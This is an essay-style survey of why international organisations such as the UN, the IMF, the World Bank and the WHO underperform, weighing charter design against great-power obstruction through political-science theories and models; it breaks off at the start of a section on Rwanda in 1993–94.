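# Do multilateral agencies fail because of their design or because great powers obstruct them?

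## Agencies, failure and the four explanations

A multilateral agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Bank, is a standing organisation that several states set up by treaty and run together. Scholars mostly call these agencies "international organisations" (IOs). *The politics of IO performance* (Gutner and Thompson, 2010) defines an IO as a body that has at least two member states, rests on an agreement among governments and keeps a permanent staff. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) cites figures of 199 such organisations in 1970 and 354 in 2005. The fifty bodies in one of Lall's comparisons together employed almost 110,000 full-time staff and spent more than $50 billion a year.

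Some agencies do their work well. The World Food Programme (WFP) brought food aid to almost 100 million people a year in the decade to 2015. Others fall far short of what their founders asked of them, and scholars disagree about why. Some blame the rules in the founding treaty, some the agency's staff, some a lack of money, and some the powerful member states that block its work, withhold funds or leave.

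The disagreement matters for proposals to create an international agency to oversee artificial intelligence. Much of what such a proposal can offer is a set of rules, such as a mandate, a voting rule and a power of inspection. Good rules can fix a failure caused by bad ones, but they do much less against a powerful state that withholds information or walks out. The states that are home to the leading AI companies would be best placed to do either.

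### How an agency works

The founding treaty, or charter, sets out the agency's mandate (the job its members have given it), the duties that states accept on joining, and any powers the agency has over members that neglect those duties. These powers are usually weak. *International Organizations* (Hurd 2014) gives the main exceptions: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, can refuse further loans; the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise trade sanctions; and the UN Security Council can authorise war. In other agencies, a state that breaks the rules mostly risks damage to its reputation.

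Member states make an agency's decisions in a governing body, which may be an assembly of all members, a smaller council or board, or both. The secretariat consists of the permanent staff and their head. Formally it serves the governing body, but in many agencies the staff propose the programmes, draft the budget and prepare the meetings, which gives them considerable influence over what members vote on. Most of the money comes from governments. Part of it is assessed contributions, the dues that every member must pay under an agreed scale. The rest is voluntary, and donors often earmark it for a purpose, place or project of their choosing. Some agencies also sell services or take private donations.

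Governments thus act both inside and outside an agency. Elsig (2010), in *The World Trade Organization at Work*, points out that WTO members make the rules as part of the organisation and then carry them out, or don't, as separate states at home. Anyone who says that "the WTO" has failed may mean the staff in Geneva, the members in session, or the members acting at home.

The voting rule determines who can stop a decision. In a governing body of thirty states, a proposal needs sixteen votes under simple majority, so fifteen opponents can block it. Under a two-thirds rule it needs twenty votes, so eleven can block it. Under unanimity, one opponent is enough. Consensus works in nearly the same way, but without a formal vote, and the chair declares the decision adopted if nobody objects. A veto is the power of a single state to block a decision. Unanimity and consensus give every member a veto,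 while on the Security Council only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have one. Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others, usually because they pay more, and a state with a large enough share can have a veto. The United States has a little over 16 percent of the votes in the IMF, whose biggest decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone.

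*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 266 organisations in 2004, of which 44 percent had majority voting, 18 percent weighted voting and 35 percent unanimity or consensus. Practice can differ from the charter. The UN General Assembly, for example, may vote by majority but often adopts resolutions by consensus. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in the use of consensus, which Gould interprets as a move towards opacity.

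### What counts as failure

An agency fails most plainly when it decides nothing. In 2003, for example, the Security Council neither endorsed nor condemned the American invasion of Iraq. This kind of failure is fairly easy to measure by counting decisions, as Sommerer and colleagues do.

An agency may also make many decisions that states ignore. The International Labour Organization writes conventions on working conditions, and Lall reports that ratification rates for most of them have fallen below 20 percent of its members. Before calling this failure, one has to check what the members agreed to do. The UN Charter, as Hurd notes, lets the General Assembly only make recommendations, so the governments that critics often accuse of ignoring its resolutions never promised to obey them.

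The third possibility, and the least visible, is that states comply but the problem does not improve. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that kept its funding, hears few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance therefore means little unless one knows the treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

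Gutner and Thompson arrange these levels as a pyramid. The agency's specific tasks, such as collecting data or writing reviews, are at the bottom. Its outputs and political effects, including whether states comply, are in the middle, and its effect on the problem itself is at the top. Good work at the bottom should "trickle up", but it may not. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization could monitor catches efficiently while the stocks ran down, and it would be unfair to blame it for the stocks if monitoring were all it could do. Judging an agency by the top level can also give it undeserved credit, because fish may recover, or a war may end, for reasons unrelated to its work.

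Students of environmental treaties have tried to deal with this by comparing the actual result with what would have happened otherwise. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, gives the standard formula:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is the actual performance, NR is the result with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result the states could have reached together. A regime is the whole set of rules and bodies that govern an issue, and an agency may be one part of it. Suppose that fishing states would catch 100,000 tonnes a year without an agreement, that 40,000 would serve them best in the long run, and that under the agreement they catch 70,000. Then E is −30,000 divided by −60,000, or 0.5, and the regime has closed half the gap between NR and CO. E is hard to measure in practice because nobody observes NR or CO. Researchers who have studied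 large sets of cases do find that regimes change behaviour more often than they solve the problem. In a set of 37 environmental cases that Young cites, half the regimes changed behaviour and 35 percent did much to solve the problem.

Assessments of an agency also depend on who is judging, which Gutner and Thompson call the "eye of the beholder" problem. Whaling and non-whaling members of the International Whaling Commission hold opposite views of its record. Bankers may be content with the IMF while anti-poverty campaigners despair of it. When the Security Council refused to approve the Iraq war, some commentators took this as proof that the Council was irrelevant, and others as proof that it was working. Agencies also evaluate themselves and have obvious reasons to be lenient, and some members may want an agency to be weak.

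Gutner and Thompson's modest remedy is to state which objective is being judged, over which period and at which level of the pyramid. The usual standard is the agency's own stated objectives, to which Lall adds cost-effectiveness and responsiveness to the people and governments it deals with. Judging agencies by their stated objectives is reasonable, but it makes agencies whose founders promised little look better than those with ambitious mandates, such as the World Bank, whose goal is a world free of poverty.

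### Four explanations and a rival

One explanation blames the weak mandates and rules in agencies' charters. Hurd traces both the successes and the failures of international organisations to the rules and powers in their charters, and to how those rules interact with the wider world. The best statistical support comes from Sommerer and colleagues, who followed 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that output grew faster where states had given up their individual vetoes, though they note that output is only one part of performance. If rules were the main cause, agencies with similar rules should perform about equally well. Lall compares two such agencies, the WFP and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Each has nearly every state as a member, an executive body of about a quarter of the members, and about 4,000 full-time staff. Yet when the British and Australian governments'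 ratings of fifty organisations were combined, the WFP came eighth from the top and the FAO fifth from the bottom. The match is not perfect, since the WFP mostly delivers food and the FAO mostly advises and collects data, but the gap is hard to explain by their charters alone.

The second explanation is bureaucratic pathology. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) uses the term for behaviour that comes from an agency's internal culture and undermines its stated goals. Routines and specialists make bureaucracies competent, but routines can become ends in themselves, and specialists can lose sight of anything outside their field. Barnett's later study of Rwanda, as Gutner and Thompson summarise it, found that UN staff saw the genocide as a civil war partly because a civil war fitted their procedures. In a more economic version of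 the explanation, associated with Vaubel and Dreher, officials pursue bigger budgets and more influence at the members' expense.

Lall draws from both versions the testable prediction that agencies with more freedom from their members should perform worse. Evidence that freer agencies do better would therefore count against both versions. Barnett and Finnemore might not fully accept this test. They say that an organisation's culture can also produce good behaviour, and that their approach explains how certain conduct becomes possible or probable but does not yield laws of the form "if X, then Y". This makes the theory hard to disprove. Gutner and Thompson add that it does not explain why some agencies become pathological and others don't, and that some agencies have hardly any bureaucracy that could become pathological.

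Fewer theorists attribute failure to underfunding. Agency heads and official reviewers make the case more often than professors do, and Gutner and Thompson give it one entry in their table of causes, "inadequate staffing, resources". If underfunding is the cause, an agency that receives a large and lasting increase should improve at the tasks the money pays for. If it keeps failing at them in the same way, money was not the problem. Responsibility for a shortage is harder to assign. If a great power cuts its payments to change an agency's policy, the shortage is a form of obstruction. If the charter never required adequate dues, it is a design flaw. Underfunding is a separate cause only where members neglect an agency without trying to achieve anything by it.

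The remaining explanation is obstruction by powerful members. A great power here means a state whose consent, money or information the agency cannot easily do without. It can obstruct the agency by vetoing decisions, blocking appointments, withholding funds or data, applying private pressure, or leaving. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) gives the starkest version of the view behind this explanation, arguing that in matters of war and peace, institutions reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied by asking why major states would then put so many resources into institutions. Mearsheimer's answer is that American policymakers dislike realism, the school that sees world politics as a struggle for power, and so believe too readily in institutions. It is unclear how far this explains why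 other major states fund them.

Lall's version is milder and more useful for studying failure. In it, states create an agency for their common benefit, but circumstances change and individual states then find it in their interest to use the agency for national ends. Lall means states in general, though strong states have more power to do this. Gutner and Thompson cite the finding that the IMF's powerful shareholders have pressed it to lend without strictly enforcing its conditions. The case for obstruction would be weaker if agencies failed badly at tasks the great powers sincerely support, or if they regularly got results over a great power's objection.

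A rival to all four explanations is that some problems are too hard for any agency. *Intergovernmental institutions* uses Miles and colleagues' (2002) distinction between benign problems, where the interests and power of states make a solution easy, and malign ones, where they make it hard. Young thinks design often matters more than difficulty. The evidence is that generally friendly states have done poorly at conserving Atlantic tuna, while rival powers built a successful regime for Antarctica at the height of the Cold War. Those cases would count against difficulty as the main cause, but they are weaker evidence for design. By Young's own account the leading states joined forces over Antarctica, so the absence of obstruction would explain the success equally well. Difficulty also overlaps with obstruction by definition, because a malign problem is partly one on which powerful states want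 different things.

### A test for telling them apart

Two counterfactual questions help to separate these causes. The first is whether a different charter would have changed the result if the powers had behaved as they did. The second is whether different behaviour by the powers would have changed it under the same charter. If only a different charter would have helped, the fault lies in the design, and if only different behaviour would have helped, it lies with the powers. If either change would have been enough, the two share the blame. If neither would have made a difference, the remaining causes to examine are the staff, the budget and the difficulty of the problem.

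Hurd compares the Security Council's response to Libya, where it authorised force in 2011, with its response to Syria, where it took no comparable step a year later. The Charter had not changed in between, but the permanent members were far more divided, so the answer to the test's second question is clearly yes. Hurd attributes much of the difference to the Council's internal rules. The rules do partly explain the failure to decide, because Russia and China vetoed draft resolutions on Syria that had majority support, and under majority voting the Council would have acted. It is much more doubtful that this action would have ended the war. Some member would still have had to send forces into a country that Russia was protecting, so the failure to stop the war was mainly a matter of power.

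Researchers can't rerun history with a different charter, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Gutner and Thompson suggest natural experiments, comparisons of the same problem before and after an agency took it up, and process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews to see what influenced it.

The states that might obstruct an agency also negotiate its rules, and *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* makes the related point that design depends on the problem states face. A weak charter can therefore result from state resistance or from the problem itself. Hurd judges that many governments would probably never have joined the UN if the General Assembly had been able to bind them. The first question should therefore also cover whether the founders could have had the better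 charter and kept the powers as members. The founders of the International Criminal Court could not do both, since the United States helped to create it but then refused to join, officially because its statute gives the prosecutor and judges too much autonomy.

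## Theories of why agencies underperform

Whether an agency's founders could have adopted a better charter depends on why they wrote the one they did. One group of theorists sees a charter as a sensible response to a problem that states share. Another sees it as reflecting who was powerful at the founding, or a bargain with people who wanted a weak agency. A third group focuses less on the charter than on what the staff and the leading state do once the agency is running.

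### Rules fitted to problems

Rational design is the most hopeful of these theories. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes that states use institutions to pursue their own goals and choose the rules accordingly. It sorts the rules into five dimensions: membership, the scope of issues covered, how much of the work a central body does, who controls decisions, and how flexible the arrangement is when circumstances change. The choice on each dimension should depend on whether states are tempted to cheat (an enforcement problem), whether they disagree about which of several deals to pick (a distribution problem), how many states are involved, and how uncertain they are about each other's behaviour, each other's aims, or how the world works. Where the world is hard to predict, for example, states should prefer flexible rules, such as the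 escape clauses in trade agreements that let a government suspend a promise in bad times.

Eight studies, on subjects from aviation to the treatment of prisoners of war, tested such conjectures. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal tabulate 37 findings in *Rational Design*, 25 of them strongly positive and 4 strongly negative. All five studies that examined the conjecture about flexibility supported it. The conjecture that states keep membership small when cheating is a serious risk failed in all three studies that examined it. States rarely expel members, and excluding the likely offender can defeat an agreement's purpose. If German factories are polluting a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany is of little use to the Dutch.

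That is a good score, but the studies only asked whether rules match problems, and an agency with well-matched rules may still do its job badly. The contributors also concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their cases, and all the cases were institutions that states had created, which Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge may bias the selection. The sample therefore excludes any agency that a powerful state blocked during negotiations.

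Rational design theory still allows for failure. Founders sometimes misread their situation or make other mistakes. Even good rules can go out of date, through what the same article calls a "stability/instability" paradox. Rules that are hard to change are valuable because governments can plan around them, but they also drift away from what members need. Sometimes members choose a weak institution. The states that negotiated the Law of the Sea treaty decided, after a sharp contest, against stronger central institutions. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, describes the spread of bodies such as the Group of Twenty and the Financial Stability Board, which typically lack a large bureaucracy and a firm basis in international law. Their members may not have wanted anything stronger, even though these bodies look weak compared with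 the IMF.

A design that suits some members of an agency may not suit others. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to make rules on patents and copyright, but the countries that generate most patents moved the issue to the WTO because it had better means of enforcement. Koremenos and colleagues present this as states picking the better design. It was better for the countries that owned the patents, so the case fits equally well with a theory in which strong states choose the rules that suit them.

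### Rules fitted to power

Mearsheimer, a realist, argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. He starts from a world with no central authority, where states can hurt each other and can never be sure of each other's intentions. This makes cooperation difficult for two reasons. States fear cheating, especially in military matters, where a cheat might gain a decisive advantage before the others could respond. They also worry about relative gains. If an agreement would be worth 10 to one state and 6 to its rival, both would be better off, but the rival may still refuse because it would fall behind by 4. On this account, members may hold back an agency that benefits all of them because it benefits one of them too much.

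If realists are right, an agency will underperform whenever its stated goals diverge from the interests of its strongest members, and redrafting its charter will achieve very little. Mearsheimer's own example was NATO. Realists argued that, with the Soviet Union gone, the alliance would have to disappear or reconstitute itself to fit the new balance of power. It survived and admitted former members of the Soviet bloc. A realist can call this reconstitution, but then it is hard to think of an outcome, other than no change at all, that would have counted against the prediction.

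The UN Security Council is a harder case for realists. Germany and Japan have been major powers for decades, yet they have no permanent seats because they cannot reverse a decision the wartime allies made in 1944–45. If institutions only reflected power, the Council would have changed by now. Ruggie (1995) also objects that American policymakers after the war had their own institutional aims for the UN, NATO and European unification, and pursued them despite opposition from realists at home. American power may explain why the United States was able to build these bodies, but not why it chose to build them in that form.

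Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that every international organisation runs on two parallel sets of rules, according to the summary in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026). The formal rules provide for decisions by consent and give weaker states a real share of power, which makes it worthwhile for them to take part. The informal rules give powerful states exceptional access when they want it, which keeps the strongest state content with formal rights that fall short of its power.

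Stone's earlier work on the IMF shows one form this access can take. During loan negotiations, the Fund's staff kept the American members of the executive board well informed and deliberately told the other members less, because a leak of the terms the Fund would accept would have weakened its bargaining position with the borrower. But this also gave the United States a chance to intervene that other governments lacked, and the secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell when it had done so.

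Even consensus can conceal unequal power. Members of the IMF and the World Bank hardly ever vote, but their voting shares always matter. Malis and colleagues quote accounts of how the chair listens to the discussion, keeps an informal tally of the weighted votes behind each speaker, and declares a consensus once the tally reaches the required majority. A single objection therefore doesn't stop a decision.

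Stone's theory implies that an agency will follow its rules in ordinary business and depart from them in the cases its leading state cares about most. These failures would not be visible in the agency's charter. The theory is easier to test than the general realist claim because researchers can check whether the departures cluster where the leading state has strong interests, as studies of political lending try to do.

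### Agencies that opponents help to design

In Stone's account, weaker states get something in return for tolerating interference. Terry Moe's theory, developed for US government agencies in 1989 and 1990, is more about people who never wanted the agency. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, quotes Moe: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

The theory attributes underperformance to two pressures, which Wikisum's notes on the 1990 chapter list as political uncertainty and compromise. The groups that get a new agency created know they may be out of power in a few years, so they protect it from their successors with detailed rules, which also prevent competent staff from using their judgement. These groups rarely have enough votes by themselves, so they have to bargain with opponents who would prefer the agency to fail and who ask for procedures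 that will slow it down. The agency therefore ends up with a design that no one would have chosen if they had only wanted it to do its job.

In a later article, *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe objects that theories of institutions borrow too much from the economics of voluntary exchange, where anyone who expects to lose from a deal can walk away. In domestic politics, the majority sets up an agency that everyone has to obey, and the losers can't walk away unless they leave the country.

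States can leave an international agency or never join it, which makes an agency harder to impose on an unwilling great power and gives that power more influence over the drafting. A bill in Congress can pass with a majority despite its fiercest opponents, but an agency meant to restrain the great powers needs them as members, so its supporters may have to accept weaker rules to get them to sign. The compromise half of Moe's theory therefore probably applies more strongly between states than within one, although Moe's own evidence is American.

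### Staff who slip out of control

Principal-agent theory focuses on an agency's staff rather than its founders. Member states (the principals) give a task to the secretariat (the agent), which knows more about the work and may want different things. Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* defines agency slack as the loss that results when the agent does not do what the principal intended. The agent may make too little effort (shirking) or move policy towards its own preferences (slippage). Principals can limit both by writing a tight mandate, screening appointees, demanding reports, and setting up other bodies to check the agent.

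These controls work poorly when the member states disagree, because they have to act together to correct a secretariat. The voting rule determines how many of them must agree. Unanimity protects each state from agency decisions it opposes, but it also lets a single state that likes what the staff did block any correction, even if they exceeded their mandate.

Slack is different from underperformance, as one of Cortell and Peterson's cases shows. Before the SARS epidemic, the WHO did not issue travel warnings and had no authority to enter a country to check whether the government was following established practice against infectious disease. Its medical staff pushed to change both, and policy moved away from what the member states had wanted. The theory calls this slippage, but it was arguably an improvement judged by the WHO's stated objective of protecting health.

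Slack is a departure from what members intend, while performance is usually judged by what the charter promises. If members privately want less than they promised, staff who obey them will underperform, and staff who disobey may do better. Principal-agent theory therefore predicts that some agencies fail because members control them too loosely and others because members control them too tightly. It gives little help in telling these agencies apart because, as Cortell and Peterson point out, it assumes that staff and states want different things without explaining what the staff want. To explain this, Cortell and Peterson turn to Barnett and Finnemore's approach, which looks at professional training and office culture.

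### Advice that leans towards the strongest member

Malis and colleagues combine the staff's motives and the power of the dominant state in one mathematical model. It describes an agency like the World Bank, where staff recommend projects and member states approve them by weighted majority. Each project has a developmental value, which nobody observes exactly, and a political value to the dominant state, which everyone knows. In the main version, the dominant state cares only about the political value. The other members care about development and any private benefit a project brings them. The staff care only about getting their projects approved.

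If a recommended project passes, the staff gain ψ. Preparing it costs them c, and if it fails they also lose ρ in reputation. They therefore recommend a project only when its probability of approval is at least

(c + ρ) / (ψ + ρ)

If an approved project is worth 3 to the staff, the burden of preparing it is 1, and a rejection harms their reputation by 1, they will want the chance of approval to be at least 2/4, or one half.

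That chance depends on the dominant state's share of the votes, α. If the dominant state supports the project, supporters need a fraction (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α) of the other members' votes to reach half the total. If it objects, they need 1/(2 − 2α). With a share of 16 percent, roughly that of the United States at the World Bank, these fractions are 40 percent and 60 percent. With a share of 30 percent, they would be 29 percent and 71 percent.

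A project backed by the dominant state needs less support from other members to pass, so the agency's staff will propose it even if it looks poor for development. A project the state dislikes has to look much better before they will risk proposing it. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" the recommendations. No one has to contact or threaten the staff, because they can work out how the vote will go. The projects the dominant state favours will therefore be worse for development on average, even though that state doesn't want to fund bad projects.

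A larger vote share for the dominant state increases the staff's bias toward projects that state supports, while greater staff expertise reduces it. When the staff can judge a project's developmental value accurately, the other members rely more on the staff's report and less on their own guesses. A good project can then pass despite the dominant state's objection, and a bad one struggles even with its support. As the staff's knowledge approaches perfection, they apply the same standard to projects the dominant state supports and projects it opposes.

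The other members sometimes want the dominant state to have more than the minimum share of votes. If the staff know little and fear defeat, they may recommend hardly anything, and a strong supporter on the board makes them bolder. But *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, shows in an earlier version of the model that as the dominant state's share approaches half, the expertise that attracted the other members stops affecting decisions, and they would rather stay out. At the IMF's founding, its chief American negotiator, Harry Dexter White, likewise warned that votes strictly in proportion to money would "destroy the truly international character of the Fund" and doubted that many countries would join on such terms.

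The dominant state also benefits from staff expertise only up to a point. More expertise helps it at first because the staff become more willing to recommend projects of every sort, including the ones it favours. Beyond that point, it loses because the staff no longer need its votes. In the earlier version, every project goes either to a friend or to a foe of the dominant state. If at least half go to foes and the staff have perfect knowledge, the dominant state will not take part. Hiring better staff to cure underperformance could therefore cause an agency to lose its most powerful member.

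The model assumes that there is a single dominant state, that it has no veto, and that states don't trade votes between projects, so the result is only as reliable as those assumptions. To support the assumption of no veto, Malis and colleagues cite a State Department count of more than 500 development-bank and IMF loans put to a vote between January 1977 and April 1978. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 passed. This shows that it had no veto, but it could still have had considerable influence, because in the model staff hold back the disliked projects that would probably lose, and those that reach the board are likely to survive an objection. Malis and colleagues also suggest that their result helps to explain American withdrawals from bodies such as the WHO and UNESCO. That is more speculative, since neither of those works mainly by weighted votes on loans.

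### Inspection that reveals too much

Agencies that inspect rather than lend face a different information problem. Koremenos and colleagues observe that reducing uncertainty is a major function of institutions, but that states are reluctant to disclose information that would make them more vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman's 2020 theory of arms control combines these two points to explain why such agreements are rare. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may show a rival where the weapons are and how to destroy them. Even a state that is complying with an agreement may therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out.

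A hypothetical example shows when this trade-off cannot be resolved. Suppose access runs from 0 to 10, inspectors need at least 5 to detect cheating, and the inspected state becomes dangerously exposed above 7. Negotiators then need to find a level between 5 and 7. But if inspectors need at least 7 and the state becomes dangerously exposed above 5, no level works. If the charter requires 7, the state will refuse to sign or will turn the inspectors away. If the charter allows only 5, the agency will carry out its inspections but miss the cheating.

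In the second case, neither different drafting nor goodwill towards the agency would help, so the failure is due to the difficulty of the problem. A technique that detects cheating with less access might help, such as an instrument that confirms how many weapons exist without revealing where they are. The trade-off also makes it harder to judge whether a state is obstructing an agency, because a state that bars inspectors may be hiding a violation or protecting a legitimate secret, and the two look the same from outside.

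### One cause at two dates

Most of these theories imply that powerful states influence an agency's charter as well as what happens under it. The rules are a result of what those states wanted, so one cannot treat them as a separate cause of failure. This is known as the problem of endogenous design.

An agency needs certain great powers as members, so each of them can demand changes to the draft charter. Each anticipates how the agency might act against it and negotiates the removal of the clause that would hurt it, such as a right of inspection or a majority vote. When such a case arises twenty years later, the agency lacks the authority it needs and fails. An investigator who reads the charter finds a clause missing and blames the design, while one who reads the negotiating records finds the government that had it removed and blames obstruction. Both are describing the removal of the same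 clause at the founding.

Because the great powers negotiate the design of agencies, simple comparisons between strong and weak charters are misleading. If agencies with strong inspection rights perform better, the rights may be the reason. But the powers may have granted strong rights only where they were willing to cooperate anyway, in which case the agency might have done nearly as well without those rights. Koremenos and colleagues defend leaving power out of their conjectures on the grounds that omitting a variable distorts the results only if it is correlated with the variables that remain. They see no reason why power should be correlated with the type of problem states face, and that may be right for their purposes. But anyone studying whether design affects performance has to expect the design to be correlated with the wishes of the powers that negotiated it.

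Weak rules can have causes other than obstruction by a state. Some are mistakes, and some suit the problem the agency was set up to address. Companies, campaigning groups and existing international organisations have also influenced the design of new ones. Showing that a weak rule is early obstruction requires evidence that a particular state sought the weakness and that other states would have accepted something stronger.

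The main reply to the argument is that charters outlive the interests that produced them and can then have effects of their own. The permanent seats on the Security Council went to the victors of 1945 and still constrain governments that had no part in the choice. Moe gives a reason that domestic agencies persist: creating one takes a strong coalition, but a weaker or quite different coalition can block its repeal. International rules persist for similar reasons. Members who benefit from them resist change, renegotiation is difficult, and governments are wary of untested alternatives.

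The reply is partly right, but a rule can stay in a charter after it has stopped constraining states. If Stone is right, a powerful state whose interests have changed can use its informal access instead of amending the charter. It can also leave, unlike the losers in Moe's account of domestic politics. A charter's survival is good evidence of independent influence only where the rule still stops a powerful state from doing something it now wants to do.

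A hypothetical example shows when a charter would deter obstruction. Each issue has a stake, which is what a powerful state would gain by stopping the agency from doing its job. The state obstructs when the stake exceeds what it would lose by obstructing. Under a weak charter, where it can quietly veto a decision or withhold a report, it would lose 4. Under a strong one, where it would have to break a clear obligation in public and perhaps forfeit benefits, it would lose 9.

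| Stake | Weak charter (cost 4) | Strong charter (cost 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Agency works | Agency works |
| 6 | Agency fails | Agency works |
| 15 | Agency fails | Agency fails |

The state lets the agency work under either charter when its stake is 3, and obstructs it under both when its stake is 15. At a stake of 6, its choice depends on the charter. In this model, design matters only for stakes between 4 and 9. The stake above which a state obstructs depends on the easiest method available. If a charter abolishes the veto but leaving is worthwhile for any member with a stake above 5, that threshold rises only from 4 to 5.

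Using the same numbers, suppose that at the founding the state expects to face one issue of each size. Under the weak charter it would obstruct twice, gaining 2 on the middling issue and 11 on the large one, or 13 in all. Under the strong charter it would obstruct only on the large issue and gain 6. It therefore gains 7 less under the strong charter and will sign it only if binding the other members is worth more than that. If not, it will hold out for the weak charter, and the agency will later fail on the middling issue because of that choice.

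A state that expects only small stakes gives up nothing by signing the strong charter. If its stake later rises from 3 to 6, the charter will bind it to a promise it would no longer make. A rise to 15 would break the agency anyway.

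## Studies inside the bureaucracy

Principal-agent theory leaves open what an agency's staff want, so some researchers have tried to find out by reading agencies' files, interviewing officials or spending time in their offices. They report that staff can defeat an agency's purpose while conscientiously following its rules. Barnett and Finnemore built a general theory on this research in 1999. Barnett also studied the UN's 1994 failure in Rwanda, which he had followed while working at the American mission in New York.

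### Where staff get their power

Barnett and Finnemore start from the German sociologist Max Weber's view that bureaucratic authority rests on general rules rather than on tradition or a leader's charisma. People who would resent an order from a foreign government may accept it from an official applying a procedure. Expertise also lets officials shape policy, not just carry it out. The World Bank has influenced development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because for decades it employed many of the most respected experts in the field.

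This power depends on the staff appearing neutral. UN peacekeeping officials, for example, spend a lot of time showing that they are not the instrument of any great power.

Staff use their authority partly to define problems and sort people into categories. Officials at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) have a large say in who counts as a refugee. They came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, so they saw no need to consult them about returning home. A task can also grow as staff work out what it requires. UN officials who train a country's police find that policing also requires courts, lawyers and a code of law, and they end up sponsoring reform of the whole legal system.

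A realist would reply that strong states mostly favour these categories and reforms anyway, so the staff's power comes from those states. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this is possible, but object that realists treat it as an axiom and never look for evidence against it. They point to studies of human rights, weapons taboos and environmental practice in which international bodies and campaigners successfully promoted policies that strong states did not support at first. Such cases are the right kind of evidence, because agreement between staff and a great power is compatible with either view.

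### Sources of dysfunction

Barnett and Finnemore define dysfunction as any behaviour that undermines an agency's stated goals. They sort explanations of it by whether the cause is inside or outside the agency and whether it is material or cultural.

| | Material cause | Cultural cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agency | Departments fight over budgets, staff and turf | Rules, routines and professional habits displace the goal |
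| Outside the agency | States disagree, or do not want the agency to fulfil its mandate | The agency adopts whatever the wider world considers legitimate, whether or not it works |

"The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations" sorts the causes of dysfunction by whether they are material or cultural and whether they arise inside or outside the organization. It reserves the word "pathology" for dysfunction caused by the organization's own culture. Obstruction by great powers is a material cause from outside. As an example of outside culture, the paper cites arrangements for controlling arms exports, many of which are multilateral because governments consider that form legitimate, without evidence that it is the most efficient way to stop the exports.

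The cells overlap in practice because conflicting demands from states can produce a structure or mission prone to pathology. An investigator who finds a harmful routine therefore still has to ask where it came from.

Barnett and Finnemore describe five ways an agency's culture can defeat its purpose. In one, the "irrationality of rationalisation", procedures become ends in themselves. UN officials came to treat elections as the sign that a peace operation had succeeded, and held them even where the evidence suggested they were premature. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN had intervened to prevent.

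"Bureaucratic universalism" means applying general knowledge where it does not fit local conditions. When Asian currencies collapsed in the late 1990s, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America. But the Asian governments had not been overspending, and the IMF later admitted that its policies had made matters worse.

The term "normalisation of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It describes how officials bend a rule once after weighing the risk, then bend it again, until their successors no longer know that anyone considered bending it risky. Before 1980, UNHCR insisted that refugees should return home only if it was safe and they were willing. Its officials gradually began to weigh this principle against other aims, such as building peace, and involuntary returns became more frequent.

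The "insulation" explanation holds that staff stop receiving or heeding information about their results. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared the World Bank's description of Lesotho with actual conditions and found that the Bank had described a country with exactly the problems it knew how to solve. Its projects there repeatedly failed. Reviewers of the WHO have also blamed an ingrained internal culture for some of its failures.

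"Cultural contestation" is a clash between parts of an agency that understand its mission differently. For example, UNHCR's Protection Division sees itself as the refugees' lawyer, while the regional bureaus have been more willing to risk sending refugees home if that would help a peace agreement or satisfy member states.

Barnett and Finnemore expect every bureaucracy to show the first three mechanisms to some extent. Vague missions, weak feedback and strong professional cultures make these mechanisms worse and help produce insulation and contestation.

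These examples convincingly describe how an agency can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that culture was the main cause. The regional bureaus' concern for member states suggests that outside pressure helped to loosen UNHCR's rule on returns. Barnett and Finnemore also say they know of no study of normalised deviance in an international organisation's decisions, and they offer the UNHCR case only as one that comes to mind.

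The examples also cannot show how common pathology is, because the cases were chosen for failure. Suppose headquarters staff reply cautiously to nine alarming cables out of ten. A researcher who studies only disasters will find cautious replies in nearly all of them, but would find them just as often in missions that went well. The article describes how the UN envoy Yasushi Akashi avoided force and the appearance of taking sides in Cambodia, with some success. He did the same in Bosnia, where critics blamed this approach for the failure to defend the UN's "safe havens". The approach was harmful only in some conditions, and finding out which ones would require studying successes as closely as failures.

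### Rwanda, 1993–94

In August 1993 the Hutu-led government of Rwanda and the Rwandese Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania. The UN sent a peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, to help carry it out. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi, and the UN did not prevent or stop the genocide.

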